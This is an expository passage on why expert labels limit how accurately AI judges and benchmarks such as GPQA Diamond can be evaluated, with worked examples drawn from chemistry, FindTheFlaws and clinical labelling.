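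Most recent work on correcting AI judges has the more modest aim of correcting their verdicts against human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the human label as the truth and the AI judge's verdict as a noisy measurement of it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected AI judge can estimate a model's accuracy more precisely than human labels alone, especially when that accuracy is near 50%. Estimates from these methods still contain the experts' errors.

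### Showing that a judge beats the average expert

It is sometimes possible to show that a model is more accurate than its annotators without ever seeing a correct label. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, compare two bounds. If K annotators' correct answers tend to coincide, or are at least independent, the average annotator's accuracy is no higher than

U = √( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) )

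where ℓᵢ is annotator i's label and the sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The other bound is a minimum for the model, and it is simply the model's agreement with the majority label. This holds if, whenever the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is better than the average annotator.

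Suppose five chemists label every pair, each is right on 80%, and they err independently. Any two of them agree on 68%, which gives a bound of U = 86.3%. The judge that is right on 98% agrees with their majority on 92.4%, which is above the bound, so it is better than the average chemist. To claim this with 90% confidence under the inequality that Xu and colleagues use, the laboratory would need about 1,000 pairs with five labels each, which would cost $125,000 at $25 a label. With only three chemists, the judge would agree with the majority on 88.0%, just below the bound of 88.7%.

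The method fails when experts share misconceptions. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are traps, on which each chemist is right only 20% of the time, and each chemist is right on 95% of the others. The average chemist is again right on 80% of all pairs. A judge that gets every trap wrong and everything else right is also right on 80%. But it agrees with the majority of five chemists on 98.7% of pairs, more than four points above U (94.2%), so the method would declare it better than the average chemist. The assumption about the model fails here because the judge nearly always repeats the majority's mistake on traps.

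Xu and colleagues concluded that, under their assumptions, several models for classifying sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another had very probably overtaken the average annotator by 2021. They also cite a 1970 finding that models trained to mimic experts' predictions could outperform those experts. This is plausible when experts apply a sound rule inconsistently, because a model can learn the rule without the lapses. A judge trained on expert labels may therefore outperform any one of the experts, but not by avoiding mistakes they all share.

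### Tests, outcomes and planted errors

A laboratory can get past expert opinion more directly by establishing the correct answer another way. In the Markovnikov example, it could run the reaction and analyse the product. For the certificate, 500 experimental results would serve as well as 500 verdicts, with the experiments' error rate replacing the chemists'. But experiments cost far more than 15 minutes of a chemist's time, and they can only settle questions about results, not which of two explanations is clearer. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* similarly suggests comparing labels with clinical outcomes.

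Software is the easiest case. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. For the programming set, they had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug into solutions to competition problems, ran each altered program against the original test cases, and kept only those that failed. Two programmers then reviewed every solution, and a computer science lecturer settled the 32 problems on which they disagreed with each other or with the original label. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried.

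A person can often check a mathematical proof without being able to find it. With its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026, OpenAI published two new proofs about the gaps between prime numbers and material for verifying them. Experts who review candidate proofs that pass an AI filter like OSVerify can still miss an error. Software can check a proof step by step if it is written in a formal language, but organic chemistry has no equivalent for most of its arguments.

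Planted errors offer another way past the limit. A chemist who deliberately writes a mistake into a solution knows the solution is wrong, even if most colleagues would overlook it. Recchia and colleagues built their science set from the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong option on each question, and experts reworked 165 of the drafts, mostly to make the errors subtler. They also recorded the step where each argument first goes wrong.

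The planted label needs a precise definition because a corrupted solution can still reach the correct answer, as four did in a smaller set of 95 mathematics and science problems. A judge that checks only the final answer would accept those four, while one that checks the reasoning would reject them.

Calibration items must come from the same source as the items judged later, so a certificate based on planted errors covers only planted errors. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors are partly artificial and may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive. For the chemistry laboratory, planted errors would work better as a supplement, for instance to check whether the judge catches mistakes that the chemists missed in each other's work.

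Annotated errors also allow a stricter test, in which the judge must describe the error in a solution. On three of the datasets, the best models of early 2025 were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but differed more in how well they identified the error. This test might expose a judge that has picked up the experts' habits and matches their verdicts without understanding the mistakes. The test is hard for people too. On the medical questions, a clinician's description of the error matched the reference description only 34% of the time.

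### More time, more references and help from AI

Experts may also become more accurate with more time and more sources to consult, but their accuracy can still be low, as in the medical set in *FindTheFlaws*. This set has 319 exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question with access to the internet and GPT-4's answer, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians matched the key on only 51% to 59% of the questions they answered.

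On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the key. Either the key or both clinicians may have been wrong. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, while the questions assumed American practice, so some of the disagreements may reflect differences in national guidelines. Recchia and colleagues marked these 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222. They had selected hard questions, so this rate of disagreement is not typical, but it does show that half an hour per question may not be enough to settle who is right.

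Experts who started from a worked solution disagreed much less. In one review, 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, checked the GPQA Diamond questions alongside step-by-step versions of the question writers' explanations. Their disagreements with the writers led the researchers to set aside only 7 of 198 questions. A good explanation can remind an expert of a forgotten fact, but it can also persuade an expert who would otherwise have objected, so the true share of faulty questions could be higher than 3.5%.

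An AI assistant can help in a similar way. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms. But experts who use such help no longer judge independently. The clinicians in the medical set all saw GPT-4's answer, and for the last 170 questions they also learned that GPT-4 did poorly on questions of this kind. One clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, while their agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed. So at least one expert's labels seem to have depended on how much that expert trusted the model.

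Suppose the chemists are right on 80% of pairs, an assistant is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chemists switch to the assistant's verdict half the time. This raises the chemists' accuracy from 80% to 85%, but it raises their agreement with the assistant from 74% to 87%. If the assistant is the same model as the judge, the judge now passes an 85% agreement target without any improvement.

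It would be safer for the assistant to give chemists evidence they can check, such as a published procedure or a calculation, without giving its own verdict. The chemists should also record a verdict before they see this evidence, so that the laboratory can measure how much the assistance changes their verdicts.

### Scores above expert agreement

Current models score high enough to make the limit of expert labels a practical problem. OpenAI reports a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models from three companies. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% and 96.1% in independent runs at two settings. The best score among the 238 models on LLM Reference's *GPQA* page is 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Epoch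 AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* also calls GPQA clearly saturated, and lists the superiority of human experts among the assumptions behind such benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis reports these scores alongside an expert accuracy of 65%, but that figure comes from the unfiltered collection, so comparing 96% with 65% exaggerates the models' lead.

One of GPQA's creators proposes using the adjusted expert agreement of 74% as a ceiling on accuracy for the unfiltered collection, which treats the other 26% of questions as faulty. He argues that a model scoring well above 74% is increasingly predicting the mistakes that question writers make. It can do this because some of those mistakes are systematic, such as a common misconception or an obvious slip in a formula. To score 90%, a model would have to match the marked answer on at least 16 of the 26 faulty questions in every hundred, whereas guessing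 among four options would match only six or seven. He considers predicting such mistakes an interesting skill, but it is different from answering science questions correctly.

For Diamond, however, he guesses that few faulty questions got through the filter, so he considers it valid to compare models well beyond 74%. He cautions that at some point further gains will again come mostly from predicting question writers' mistakes.

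That point may be close. According to LabIndex, an analysis by Epoch AI put the ceiling on Diamond at about 95%, with 5% to 10% of the questions invalid. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, missing about 8 of the 198 questions. If 5% of the questions (about 10) are faulty, it matched the marked answer on at least two of them, which could easily be luck. If 10% (about 20) are faulty, it matched at least 12, and luck is an unlikely explanation. It might have shared the question writers' misconceptions, predicted their mistakes, or seen the answers during training.

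Experts could review the eight questions the model missed, with access to both answers and the reasoning. That would take a few days at most and show how many of the eight were the writers' mistakes. The review would miss any question on which the model and the writer made the same mistake, because that question would be among the other 190.
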